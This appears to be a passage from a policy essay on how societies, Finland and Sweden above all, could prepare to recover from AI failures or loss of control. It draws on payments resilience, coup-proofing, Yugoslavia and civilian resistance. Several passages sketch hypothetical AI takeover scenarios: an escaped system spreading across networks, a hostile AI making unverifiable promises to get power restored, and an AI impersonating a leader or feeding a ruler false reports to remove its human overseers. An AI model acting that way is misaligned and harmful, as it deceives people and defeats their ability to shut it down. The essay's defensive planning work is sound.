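Preparation may also keep some cases from becoming irreversible. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes, when it still relies on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet spread to others. Leaders who already knew that their hospitals could manage without networks would be less likely to spend that period arguing about it.

Defence against a very capable system would have to rely mostly on other protections. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND research into physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Robots could, for instance, contain hardware that stops them unless a human-controlled site keeps renewing their permission to operate. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, another forum post, points out that such defences, if they worked, would also protect against a person or a rogue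 state using an obedient AI to seize power. These defences are security engineering, though, and total defence contributes to them only by making it easier to live with the results.

The value of these models depends largely on how capable the first seriously uncontrolled system is compared with the institutions facing it. Money is better spent on prevention if that system will almost certainly overwhelm them, but there is good reason to prepare if a series of lesser failures is likely to come first. Nobody has evidence that settles which to expect, and a country can do some of both.

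### No unaffected ally, and nobody to negotiate with

Ukraine has had help from countries that were not under attack, but an AI system running on networks in many countries could cause trouble in all of them at once. Gruetzemacher doubts that any single nation could manage such an incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty.

He mentions sovereignty because countries that had shut down would press any country that hadn't to join them. That country could send food and spare parts, but its data centres might also be keeping the AI system running. A more complete shutdown would leave less help available from outside.

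A large country could perhaps manage alone. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* assumes no foreign trade, and studies the United States partly because it has large food reserves and many kinds of industry. Finland and Switzerland have neither on that scale, and some of Finland's compulsory oil stocks may be held abroad. Small states would benefit from agreeing beforehand who could switch off last, who would make transformers and who would get them first.

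War also involves an enemy who wants something, so governments can threaten it, bargain with it and agree on a pause. After an accidental cascade there is nobody to negotiate with. A hostile AI might be able to negotiate, but nobody would have a good way to check its promises, and it would have a strong reason to promise whatever got the power switched back on.

An accident is easier to recover from than a war in one way, because no enemy is waiting to strike again when repair crews arrive. But a war can end with a ceasefire that both sides announce. After an accident, officials would have to decide for themselves when the danger was over, using evidence that might never be conclusive, while fuel supplies ran down.

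## Does this capacity still work without computer networks and AI?

While officials decided whether the danger was over, everyone else would depend on stocks and services with the networks off. The first of the four tests is whether a capacity works without the failed system. Finland's stored goods did well on this test, but moving and milling them looked less certain. Companies use computers at almost every step between the goods and the people who need them, and many are now adding AI.

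Security of supply used to mean energy, logistics and stocks, according to slides by Finland's supply agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2026). In the agency's shorthand, it now means energy plus computer systems, logistics plus data, and stocks plus software.

### From the silo to the till

Suppose the Finnish government releases grain from a state store, and the flour has to reach a shop in Oulu. The table sketches how each step commonly works and what staff could do without networks. Companies differ, and the last column is an inference.

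| Step | On an ordinary day | Without networks |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Officials e-mail an order and look up the batch in a register | A signed letter and a printed register, if anyone printed it |
| Milling | Computers inside the mill control the machinery | The same, until a fault needs the supplier's remote help |
| Ordering | Tills report sales, and software works out the next delivery | Last week's delivery again |
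| Transport | Drivers get routes and delivery notes on a screen | Paper notes, and drivers who know the way |
| Fuel | Unstaffed pumps check the driver's card online | The haulier's own tank, or a station that gives credit |
| Staff | Employees see their shifts in a phone app | A roster on the wall |
| Sale | Tills look up prices, and card terminals contact the bank | Handwritten prices, cash and offline card payments |

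None of these seven substitutes is difficult, but all of them have to work. If each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is 48%. At 99% each, it is 93%. Companies therefore learn more by practising the whole chain together, as they did in TIETO26, than by each testing its own part.

In Sweden, a cyberattack has already disrupted the last step in supplying food, which is selling it to customers. In July 2021 criminals attacked customers of the American software company Kaseya, and the attack reached a firm that ran the tills for Coop, a large Swedish supermarket chain. Nobody had singled Coop out as a target, but it closed about 800 shops because it couldn't take payment. It still had food, staff and electricity.

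Finland's interior ministry published a national risk assessment on 2 November 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Riskiarvio* (2026), it describes how a cyberattack or sabotage of the grid could cause a long power cut that brings down payments and telecommunications, and gradually logistics and water supply too. There isn't enough backup power to keep every local shop's freezers running. The ministry considers such a blackout entirely possible but doesn't estimate when it might happen, and it leaves the remedies to other authorities.

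False data could do more harm than missing data. A wholesaler that can't see its stock figures will send someone to count the sacks, while one with wrong figures may send its lorries to an empty warehouse. The agency's slides list decisions steered by manipulated information as a separate danger.

Food companies, ports and transport were near the bottom of the supply agency's January 2026 ranking of critical industries by cyber defence, reported in Demokraatti's *Raportti* (2026), while finance, telecoms and IT came out best. Most companies were above the basic level, but the most common weaknesses, including too little practice and poor control of risks from suppliers, were the same as three years earlier.

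A low rank doesn't necessarily mean that a company would cope badly without computers, because the agency measured how well companies protect their digital systems. It also noted that food, ports and transport had generally digitised more slowly. A port that scored poorly could keep unloading ships if its foremen still remembered the paper forms, while even a bank with a very good score could have no way of working by hand.

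### Seven days of offline payments

Nordic authorities have done more to keep an alternative for payment than for any other step. Normally a card terminal checks with the customer's bank whether there is money in the account. When the terminal is offline, it and the card's chip approve the purchase within limits the bank has set in advance. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it when the connection returns.

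Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed a target with banks, card companies and shops. The target was for people to be able to buy food, medicines and fuel with a physical card and a PIN during a data outage of up to seven days by 1 July 2026. Swish, the phone app that most Swedes use to pay one another, can't replace cards in an outage because it needs a connection.

The time limit exists because offline payment is a form of credit. A customer with 300 kronor in the bank could spend 500 in each of four shops, since no terminal has a record of the purchases at the other shops. Someone has to bear the loss, so banks cap the amounts. The longer the outage lasts, the less anyone knows about who can pay. The terminals and tills also need electricity. Offline card payments would work well in a five-day network shutdown, but they would stop halfway through a two-week one, and a power cut could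 stop them on the first day.

People can pay with cash without electricity or a bank's approval. The Riksbank advises every adult to keep about 1,000 kronor at home, enough for a week's necessities. After that, people would need more notes, but cash machines depend on the same networks as card payments. Shops would also need change, a cash box and a cashier who can work out totals without a computer. Swedish shops have long been free to refuse cash, and the Riksbank has pressed for a law requiring sellers of essentials to accept it.

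In 2025 Tuomas Välimäki, a board member of the Bank of Finland, said that Finland was working on offline card payments with Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia. Finnish preparedness advice also tells households to keep some cash and more than one kind of card. Finland's Financial Stability Authority runs a backup account system, a measure that Sweden's plan doesn't include. If a bank's own systems break down badly, its customers can keep making everyday payments through the backup. But the backup also depends on a computer network, so it does little in a network shutdown.

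An alternative to digital systems is hard to maintain in years when nobody needs it. Only about one in ten purchases in Swedish shops is in cash, so each cash machine and security van serves fewer people every year and costs more per banknote. Unlike Swiss shelters, cash has no second use to sustain it, so it may survive only if the law requires shops to accept it every day.

Neither payment arrangement would last as long as the grain reserves. A government with six months of flour but only a week of working payments would need ration cards by the second week, or shopkeepers willing to sell on credit and record the debts by hand. Village shopkeepers could probably offer credit because they know their customers, but a supermarket outside Stockholm would struggle to do so.

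### A monitoring service of the state's own

In 2022 Finland's supply agency began piloting a service that monitors social media for covert manipulation, and on 2 December 2026 it made the service permanent. The agency says it built the service to withstand disruption and to be independent of commercial services, so that officials can still use it in a widespread crisis (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2026).

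The analysts collect public posts and use computational methods to look for inauthentic behaviour, such as networks of fake profiles and activity no human could manage, like posting every two minutes for a week without sleeping. They then tell authorities and companies what is happening. They don't judge whether a post is true or say who is behind a campaign.

Those limits make the service more useful after a loss of control than it might seem. If thousands of accounts suddenly urged Finns to reconnect their routers, officials would need to know quickly that the accounts were automated, even if they couldn't tell whether Russia, a criminal gang or an escaped AI system was running them. A shutdown would make this monitoring necessary, but it could also disable the monitoring if the state ran it on an AI company's cloud.

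This independence is limited because the posts come from commercial platforms. With the networks off, the analysts would have no posts to study, and rumours would spread by word of mouth, which software could not track. The service would be most valuable before a shutdown and during reconnection.

### The August warning

The strongest Finnish warning about AI dependence came on 27 August 2026, in a study for the Prime Minister's Office by the state research centre VTT and Hanken School of Economics. Peter Ylén, who leads VTT's foresight work, and Christian Fjäder, a professor of practice at Hanken, presented the study. Hanken's *Future of Critical Functions (FUFU)* also lists Virva Tuomala, Anna Aminoff and Gyöngyi Kovács on the Hanken team.

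Hanken's *Study* reports on research into which functions Finland will be unable to do without over the next 20 years. The researchers searched systematically for early signs of change (horizon scanning), mapped how the functions depend on one another, compared scenarios and held workshops with experts. They grouped the functions into eight areas of need, from food and water to democracy and equality. All eight depend on reliable energy and digital capabilities.

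*Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta* (Jarmala, 2026) reports researchers' finding that dependence on AI in critical systems is growing faster than anyone can manage it. Experts in the workshops worried about keeping official registers and patient records on foreign servers, and about relying on single cloud suppliers. Ukraine, however, moved its registers to foreign clouds to protect them from missiles, so the right choice depends on which danger a country expects first.

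The study also raises the danger that an AI supplier could change its prices at short notice, even when nothing has failed. A hospital that had rebuilt its work around the service would have to pay. The researchers want public buyers to consider how a supplier might charge in future as well as what it charges now.

Their eleven recommendations include creating a permanent national body to coordinate the work and searching for the points where a disruption would do the most damage. The most useful one for recovery is to set time-based thresholds for resilience, which inspectors could check. A waterworks, for instance, might have to show that it could run for 14 days without its cloud service.

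Scanning and workshops are good ways to notice a problem early, but they can't show how many organisations would stop working if their AI did. The study also doesn't necessarily represent the Finnish government's view.

### Using AI and needing it

The closest thing to a count is a spring 2026 survey of organisations critical to security of supply, run by Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency. Only 54 answered, and Traficom calls the results indicative. According to Traficom's *Liite* (2026), 90% used AI, and none had adopted it and then stopped. Of the users, 29% (about 14 organisations) used it in tasks critical to their core business, and 19% had autonomous systems such as AI agents.

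Governance was patchier. Only 41% had worked out how someone might attack their AI systems, and 35% weren't sure that their organisation had adopted AI safely. Traficom's *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026) concludes that many organisations are adopting AI faster than they can develop the security and management to go with it.

None of these figures shows how many organisations need AI. An organisation needs AI if losing it would leave the organisation unable to deliver what people depend on in time to prevent harm. A power company whose engineers ask a chatbot to summarise manuals uses AI but could easily work without it. If the company had dismissed those engineers because the software could plan repairs, it would need AI. Traficom could find out by also asking when each organisation last did the work with the AI switched off.

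People still seem to make the final decisions in most industrial control. ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* cites Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania, who knows of no Finnish industrial network in which AI changes the settings without human approval. Companies want an explanation of each proposed change first, and some require a second expert to check even changes made by a human. Lindfors expects them to loosen these limits as the technology proves reliable. He works for a vendor and is describing the market he knows, so he may have missed an exception. Still, production managers have reason to be cautious, because one wrong setting can stop a factory.

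Some work may come to need AI because there is too much of it for people to handle. In the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finnish Military Intelligence Review 2026* (2026), the intelligence chief, Major General Pekka Turunen, writes that "in the future" nobody will be able to manage the flood of information without extensive use of AI. This is a forecast, not a claim that his analysts are helpless without AI today. If he is right, training more people won't remove the dependence, because no army could hire enough readers. In a shutdown, his staff would have to choose a few sources and miss the rest, and they could practise making that choice beforehand.

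The technology industry draws a different conclusion from the same dependence. In *Tekoäly ja datakeskukset korostuvat varautumisessa* (Lounasheimo, 2026), Akseli Koskela, head of foresight and preparedness at the industry association Technology Industries of Finland, says that data centres and AI capacity are now as critical as the power grid or ports, and that the state should treat them accordingly in its preparedness and industrial policy. The association's members would benefit from that, but Koskela also concedes that Finland's data, cloud services, AI models and much of its cyber defence come from international companies.

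Koskela is probably right that data centres deserve better protection. Closing them is supposed to be the mildest step on Gruetzemacher's ladder. But if they become as important as the grid, as Koskela claims, closing them will do nearly as much harm as cutting the power, and officials will hesitate nearly as long before doing it. A government that accepts Koskela's view should therefore pay for ways of managing without data centres as well as for guards and backup generators.

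Some managers seem willing to limit digitalisation. In DNV Cyber's *How Cyber resilient is Finland?*, 47% of 200 surveyed executives in Finnish critical infrastructure would support slowing some digitalisation of essential systems if it reduced cyber risk. Of 500 members of the public, 61% would accept limits on digital convenience to protect infrastructure. DNV Cyber sells security services, so it benefits from concern about cyber risk. The survey also asked executives to suppose that slowing down would reduce risk, and it didn't mention a price. They might answer differently if they had to consider budgets and competitors.

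Complete independence isn't possible. Digital Watch's *Finland links communications networks to security and digital growth* describes a Finnish report on communications networks that sets the goal of managing critical dependencies and keeping alternatives where the effects of failure would be greatest. By that standard, paper rosters and cash in food shops are much higher priorities than a Finnish rival to the large AI models.

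### Defending with AI

Security specialists raise the serious objection that defenders who refuse to use AI will lose to attackers who use it. They add that paper forms do little to help a country whose grid has gone down in a cyberattack.

The main argument for automated defence is speed. According to a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a software flaw into a usable attack, but frontier AI models can do it in minutes or hours. Defenders relied on the longer delay to install repairs. Speakers at a Nordic security conference concluded that society can keep functioning only if companies automate their protection and share information fast (Lounasheimo, 2026, *Tekoäly kiihdyttää kyberhyökkäyksiä, puolustuksen on pysyttävä mukana*).

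It is less clear how much defensive work AI can take over. *Kybersää* (2026), a bulletin from Finland's national cyber security centre (Kyberturvallisuuskeskus), cites forecasts that AI could handle half of today's defensive tasks by 2028. Anssi Kärkkäinen, the centre's director-general, says in Traficom's *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) that AI does not replace experts, at least for now.

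The European Systemic Risk Board warns that companies rushing to defend their systems may cut back on testing their repairs, which could cause malfunctions and outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. No attacker was involved, but technicians still had to go to many of the machines and restart them by hand.

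That failure was so large because so many organisations used the same product, and the same could happen with AI. Suppose ten food companies each rely on an AI model that has a 1% chance of being down on any given day. If the models are separate and fail independently, the chance that all ten are down together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten companies use the same model, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of companies affected is the same either way, but they can cover for each other only if they don't all fail at once. Traficom's *Cybersecurity scenarios 2035* likewise expects some of the worst risks to arise where technological dependencies concentrate and accumulate.

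Defenders have good reason to use AI, provided they use more than one model, can undo what the AI has done, and keep enough people who could do the job without it, if more slowly. The last condition is the most expensive, because it means paying people for skills the company seldom uses. Estonian officials, bankers and academics have written a national doctrine on the problem, *National cyber resilience in the age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026).

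This question would matter most after a shutdown. Cyber defenders would have little to do while the networks were off, but computers would have to be checked before people reconnected them. If a hospital group had 12,000 machines and 20 technicians could each check 30 a day, the work would take 20 days. AI might do it in one, but people would then be relying on an AI system to certify that another AI system was gone, and the two might be built on the same model.

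The hospitals could compromise by letting the AI check everything and having the technicians recheck 300 machines chosen at random. If all 300 are clean, the hospitals can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the machines are infected, assuming that a technician would recognise an infection. That would be reassuring enough to reopen the wards after an ordinary software fault, but nearly 120 of the 12,000 machines could still be infected, and a hostile system might need only one of them.

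## Could an autocracy that runs on AI keep such a capacity?

Technicians who can check a hospital's computers by hand are useful after any failure of AI, but an autocrat has a reason to limit how many he keeps, because people who can run a town without the state's systems could also run it without him. Food stored for a power cut would be just as useful to a town during a general strike, and trained reservists with rifles are a more obvious danger to him.

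Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. As *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* explains, leaders need armed forces against foreign threats, but a stronger army is also better able to overthrow those leaders. In an automated autocracy the dilemma would extend beyond the army, because the people able to repair the state would include electricians, mayors and charity workers.

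### What it costs to guard against a coup

Coup-proofing means arranging a state's forces so that none of them can overthrow the ruler. One common form divides the military into rival organisations that hold one another in check (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015, *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*). For example, Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard separate from Iraq's regular army, then added a Special Republican Guard to watch the Republican Guard. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* describes two other methods: limiting communication between the branches, and promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit.

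Armies run this way tend to fight badly. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, conclude that the more a country coup-proofs compared with its opponent, the worse it does on the battlefield. They blame weaker leadership, less initiative and poor coordination between units. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, points out that rival forces also take money away from the regular army. A ruler who fears a coup may then refuse to send his best troops far from the capital. Coup-proofing causes the most trouble in such cases, according to Powell (2017) in *Leader Survival Strategies*.

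These are correlations, and a badly run country may be more likely both to fear coups and to lose wars. Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* partly answers this objection by finding that coup-proofing regimes are substantially less likely to win even after controlling for regime type and material strength. It is less certain that coup-proofing protects the ruler. Several studies that Powell cites found that rival forces make coups less likely, but Böhmelt and Pilster mention one that found no such effect.

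Nobody has studied how coup-proofing affects recovery from an AI failure, but it weakens the same qualities that repair work needs. Imagine that the networks are off and a port 400 kilometres from the capital has no water. The best-equipped engineers are guarding the palace. The army has other engineers and the interior ministry has diesel, but the ruler has forbidden their officers to deal with each other directly, and the local commander, who was appointed for his loyalty, waits for an order.

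### Yugoslavia spreads its weapons

At least one authoritarian state nevertheless armed its citizens and kept them armed for two decades. Yugoslavia was a communist federation of six republics, ruled until 1980 by Josip Broz Tito, who feared a Soviet invasion. In *The military structure, strategy and tactics of the warring factions*, a report for the United Nations, Bassiouni (1994) explains that Yugoslav planners thought Belgrade could not be defended and concluded that the federal government would be unable to direct a war from there. After Soviet-led troops occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia adopted a law that prepared the whole country to fight without its capital.

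The federal army would delay the invader with tanks and aircraft. The Territorial Defence, which the republics organised, would then fight a guerrilla war. The CIA's *Yugoslavia* (1991) counted about 20,000 units, based in towns, districts and even single factories, with a wartime strength of almost 900,000 people. Nearly all of them were civilians who had done military service. Their weapons, mostly old German and Soviet ones, lay in hundreds of depots and hiding places. If an enemy destroyed a republic's headquarters, each unit was supposed to continue on its own.

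The Territorial Defence did very well on two of the four tests, independence from the centre and spread. It was weaker on practice, since the CIA thought its refresher training was sporadic at best, and weaker still on command. The federal army and the territorial forces both ultimately answered to a federal presidency whose members came from the republics and provinces. This hardly mattered while Tito lived, because he held nearly all the power and the Communist Party had its own chain of command inside the army. After his death, nobody knew whom the units would obey if the members of the presidency fell out.

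Tito's example shows that an autocrat can keep such a capacity if he fears an invader more than his own people and has a party to supervise it. But the capacity still existed after he died and the party lost control of it.

### The order of 15 May 1990

Slovenia, then a Yugoslav republic, held its first multi-party elections in April 1990. On 15 May, the day before the new government took office, Yugoslav authorities ordered the Slovenian Territorial Defence to move its weapons into federal army stores. *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance* (Šteiner, 2026) describes the transfer as only partly successful. According to the broadcaster RTV Slovenija, Slovenia's defence minister, Janez Janša, forbade the transfer on 17 May, and the republic's presidency backed him the next day.

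Slovenian officials said they had lost only half their weapons. In Croatia, the army collected so many that the CIA considered the republic's Territorial Defence effectively disarmed. The difference was partly luck and partly speed. Some Slovenian depots still held their weapons when Janša's order arrived, whereas if everything had been in one large store, Slovenia would have kept either all of its weapons or none.

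STA's *Creation of own army important piece in independence puzzle* describes how several Slovenian ministers and officers then secretly planned a separate force. Their cover was "national protection", a kind of home guard that Slovenian law still provided for and no other republic had. *Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection (MSNP) between Strategic Concept and Tactical Realisation* calls it "existing but antiquated". In September the Slovenian parliament amended the constitution and took command of the Territorial Defence, and in October the interior minister dissolved the secret force. Switzerland's P-26 had also worked in secret, but Slovenia's force answered to ministers of an elected government and lasted only months.

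Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991. Federal armoured columns set off for the Italian border the next day, and unarmed civilians were the first to obstruct them, according to The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia's Ten-Day War*. By its count, 22,300 federal soldiers were in Slovenia at the start, facing 16,000 members of the Territorial Defence and 10,000 police. The Slovenians blocked roads and surrounded barracks, and the fighting ended after ten days with about 65 soldiers and police dead.

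A half-disarmed local force had driven off a much better-armed army, but politics had helped. Few Serbs lived in Slovenia, and Serbia's leaders cared much less about keeping it than about keeping Croatia and Bosnia. Many federal conscripts came from other republics and had little idea why they were there. Three months earlier, the CIA had expected any full-scale civil war to be long and end in stalemate, which was closer to what happened further south.

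### The same structure in Croatia and Bosnia

Croatia replaced its lost weapons by smuggling and buying abroad, and built a new force of at least 40,000 around its police. From September 1991 it also besieged federal barracks to capture what was inside. In Bosnia, the old plans helped the Serb side much more than the others. Yugoslav planners had put many of their depots and arms factories there because the mountains suited guerrilla war. By 1992 the federal army was mostly Serb and controlled the depots, and Bassiouni writes that Serb paramilitaries got access to them.

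Towns and villages formed their own units under local politicians, often without uniforms or a clear superior. All sides committed war crimes, though Serb forces committed the largest number and most of the victims were from Bosnia. Bassiouni attributes the crimes partly to the lack of effective command, which resulted from the decentralised structure. He also holds political and military leaders responsible for ordering or permitting the crimes, and suspects that some kept the chain of command obscure to deny responsibility.

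The CIA saw "the groundwork for civil war" in Yugoslavia's two sets of forces, the federal army and the Territorial Defence. They help explain how the country could fight itself, but it did so because leaders chose to carve out ethnic territory. Without the Territorial Defence, the federal army would still have had tanks, and Slovenia and Bosnia would have had less to resist with. The attempt to disarm the republics made things worse in one respect, because it left some of them much weaker than others.

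If a country relies on dispersed forces to recover from a failure of AI, it needs an agreed rule for who commands them when the centre is silent or disputed. A provincial governor who hasn't heard from the capital for a month may start to act as an independent ruler. Dispersing grain and hand pumps carries far less of this risk than dispersing rifles, although hungry neighbours may quarrel over grain too.

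### A militia that belongs to the party

An autocrat might hope to avoid fragmentation by arming only his supporters. Venezuela's Bolivarian Militia is the best-known recent example. It consists of civilians with some military training and answers to the president. The government has claimed that it has more than four million members, in a country of fewer than 30 million people. The militia celebrates its anniversary on 13 April, the day President Hugo Chávez returned to power after a failed coup in 2002.

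The ruling party also has its own neighbourhood units. When protests spread in February 2014, President Nicolás Maduro called on these units, along with the communal councils and armed groups of supporters, to put the protests down. From 2016, local committees with close ties to the party distributed subsidised boxes of food, which gave families that relied on the boxes good reason not to annoy the neighbours who sat on the committees.

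On paper, such a militia would pass three of the four tests, because it doesn't need AI to function, humans command it, and it holds exercises. It also has members in every town, but if all four million wait for one man's order, he alone holds the capacity, so it isn't spread. In January 2026 American forces captured Maduro in Caracas in a single night, and his vice-president took over. Despite its size, the militia didn't prevent the capture, though this is weak evidence about its quality, since few reservists anywhere could stop a helicopter raid.

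A party militia would be particularly unreliable against a hostile AI system inside the state. Its organisers choose members for their obedience to the leader, so a system that could imitate his voice or use his accounts might misuse them more easily than it could a fire brigade. The militia could still do useful work after an accident, such as carrying water, though its members might help other party members first.

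### Refusing to work for a usurper

Citizens can also resist without weapons. In civilian-based defence, they prepare to refuse cooperation with an invader or usurper. The British scholar Adam Roberts edited an influential book on the idea in 1967, and the American Gene Sharp developed it over the following decades. Both started from the premise that rulers depend on other people. If enough officials, workers, police and soldiers stop helping a usurper, he may be unable to govern even if he occupies every ministry.

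In March 1920, right-wing troops took over Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money without a valid signature. A general strike stopped the trams, the power and the newspapers. Kapp gave up after about four days.

The Germans of 1920 improvised, and Sharp concluded that no country had ever carried out civilian-based defence from a prepared plan. No state has made it a main part of its security policy, though Sweden included it to a limited extent and the Baltic states took an interest around 1991. Its supporters can therefore point to many encouraging stories, but it has never been fully tested.

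Automation would remove much of the leverage that staff have when they refuse to cooperate. Kapp needed a banker to accept his signature, while an automated payment system might release the money to anyone with the right credentials. A strike by benefits staff would hurt nobody if software had already taken over their work.

People would keep some leverage as long as the machines depend on their work. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, drivers deliver fuel to power stations, and a few foreign factories make the most advanced chips. A small group of technicians might do more damage by staying at home than 10,000 clerks once could. But a ruler can watch, pay or threaten a small group much more easily, and better robots would make the group even smaller.

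Non-cooperation also works poorly against an AI system that nobody controls. A usurper usually wants a working economy and some recognition, which a strike can deny him, but a hostile AI might need only electricity and computers. People could still refuse to reconnect its networks after a shutdown, which would make civilian-based defence a useful supplement.

### When a soldier can't refuse

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about force. Even dictators have had to rely on other people, including soldiers, and this has spread power through society. Advanced AI could remove this constraint by letting a leader replace people with systems loyal only to him, so that he would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

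Human soldiers have sometimes been a decisive check on the people who command them. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. But soldiers often obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors had him arrested and the army went in without him. Refusal works only if enough people refuse at once, and each has to guess what the others will do.

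Davidson and his colleagues would let armies use AI, but they want governments to buy it from several suppliers, to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, and to ensure that no single person directs enough of them to stage one. A well-designed machine might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript. These rules are sensible for a democracy, but an entrenched autocrat would have no reason to adopt them. If courts or a parliament could force him to, they would already have limited his power.

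According to a comment under *AI-enabled coups*, anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use humans to control the AI at the same time. A human coup could therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over afterwards. The soldiers whom the ruler dismissed because they might disobey him could also have switched off the AI.

### Does trust come first?

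The Nordic systems seem to depend on trust, because companies have to tell competitors and officials about their weak points. If people will only prepare with a state they already trust, an autocracy is unlikely to copy the method successfully.

Finns trust their institutions more than most people do. In an OECD survey in 2023, just under half said they had at least moderately high trust in the national government, compared with about two in five across the countries surveyed. But a comparison of countries can't show whether trust produced the system or resulted from it. Prosperity, low corruption and a fear of Russia could have helped both.

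The histories of individual countries are more informative, though none is a clean test. Sweden remained a high-trust country while it gave up its stockpiles, so trust alone isn't enough to maintain the capacity. Ukraine's experience suggests that trust in politicians isn't necessary at the start. According to the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, only 27% of Ukrainians trusted the president in December 2021, and 84% did a year later. But about 70% already trusted the army before the invasion, and nearly as many trusted volunteers, so there were trusted groups for people to join.

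Finland's past suggests that trust can grow out of shared effort. In 1918 a civil war between Reds and Whites killed about 1% of the population. The victorious Whites kept a militia, the Civil Guard, which many workers regarded as an enemy. The Social Democrats and the Civil Guard didn't agree that party members could join the militia until 1940, when Finns from both camps were fighting the Soviet Union. But two decades of elections, land reform and compromise had helped make that agreement possible, and Yugoslavia shows that joint training doesn't create trust by itself.

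Trust is probably both a cause and a result of this capacity, and a country can begin with less trust than Finland has now. At the start, people may need to trust the state only in a few specific ways. A shopkeeper who admits that his freezers have no backup power must expect help rather than a fine, and volunteers who keep a list of members must believe that the police won't use it against them. An automated autocracy would struggle to earn even this limited trust. Surveys there wouldn't measure trust reliably, because people who think the state is watching may say they trust it when they don't.

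### A ruler who fears his own AI

A ruler might still come to fear his AI systems more than his people. He could keep state stocks of food and fuel, install hand-operated valves and switches, and employ a few thousand trained operators. These measures would not require him to arm anyone or let charities organise.

Autocracies can stockpile supplies. Chinese officials have said that the state's wheat and rice reserves could feed the country for more than a year. They have also prosecuted depot managers for fraud, including recording grain that did not exist. A free press or a suspicious opposition might have found such fraud earlier.

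*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that rulers who have weakened their own armies look for other ways to counter foreign threats, such as alliances or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A ruler who has weakened his society might likewise look for technical ways to protect against an AI failure, which is another reason to take this case seriously. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a limited reserve could appeal to him.

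| What he keeps | Yearly chance of losing power to the AI | To his people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Stocks and manual controls | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Full total defence | 1.5% | 4% | 5.5% |

The autocrat would choose stockpiles and manual controls. The population might prefer full total defence, which protects best against the AI and also gives them a better chance of removing him. If the numbers were different, he might keep nothing, or arm everybody, as Tito did.

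A limited reserve would probably be enough for a few days without networks. A long power cut would require the local authorities, companies and voluntary organisations that an autocrat would be most reluctant to strengthen. The versions he could tolerate would be less useful, though these versions are inferred rather than drawn from any one country.

| Part of the system | What he might fear | What he might keep instead |
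|---|---|---|
| Household stocks | Towns that can outlast a siege or strike | Guarded state depots |
| Local authorities | Mayors with money and followers | Appointed officials who await orders |
| Voluntary organisations | Networks he can't see into | Branches of the ruling party |
| Reservists | Armed citizens | Unarmed work brigades |
| Manual controls | Operators who could cut off the capital | Two keys, held by rival services |

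Splitting the two keys between rival services is a small-scale form of coup-proofing. It would make it harder for one crew to blackmail the ruler, but nobody could open the valve if the services couldn't reach each other during a blackout. The ruler could reduce that risk by letting the crews get to know and trust one another, but he would dislike this because it would also make it easier for them to conspire against him.

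Fear of a foreign enemy can ease the dilemma. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, because war removes many of the ways elites can plot. A danger from the ruler's own AI might not have the same effect. It could show the elites around him that he had lost control of the machines that kept him in power, and give them a good reason to act against him first.

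The ruler's estimate of each danger would also depend on his sources. In an automated autocracy, reports on what citizens are saying and planning would come largely from AI. If a hostile system reported that the operators were plotting, the ruler might dismiss them himself, and the system wouldn't have to attack them or the depots.

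## What has been proposed for AI emergencies, and what would it cost?

Elected governments can openly ask their people to keep reserves and skills that an autocrat would fear in their hands. A few writers have proposed doing this for AI emergencies, modelled on civil or total defence. Most of these proposals date from 2026, and most are better suited to attackers who use AI than to an AI system that nobody controls.

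### From adaptation to total defence

The general idea is slightly older. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that efforts to manage advanced AI focus too much on which systems companies build and release. They called for more adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread. They compared this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also adapt to the warming that still occurs.

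For a cyberattack on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. For a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, they suggest limits on automation, human oversight, and removing harmful systems from decision-making roles. They mention no backups or drills for the second case, although an office that removes its AI system needs another way to make decisions. They offer these lists only as illustrations.

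The proposal that borrows most directly from total defence is the Estonian-led doctrine by Raieste and colleagues. They want each country to define in law a "minimum viable state", the few functions whose loss would threaten lives, public order, interbank payments or the constitution within minutes or hours. These functions include emergency calls and the population register. Taxes and benefits are one level lower because they can run at reduced capacity for hours or days.

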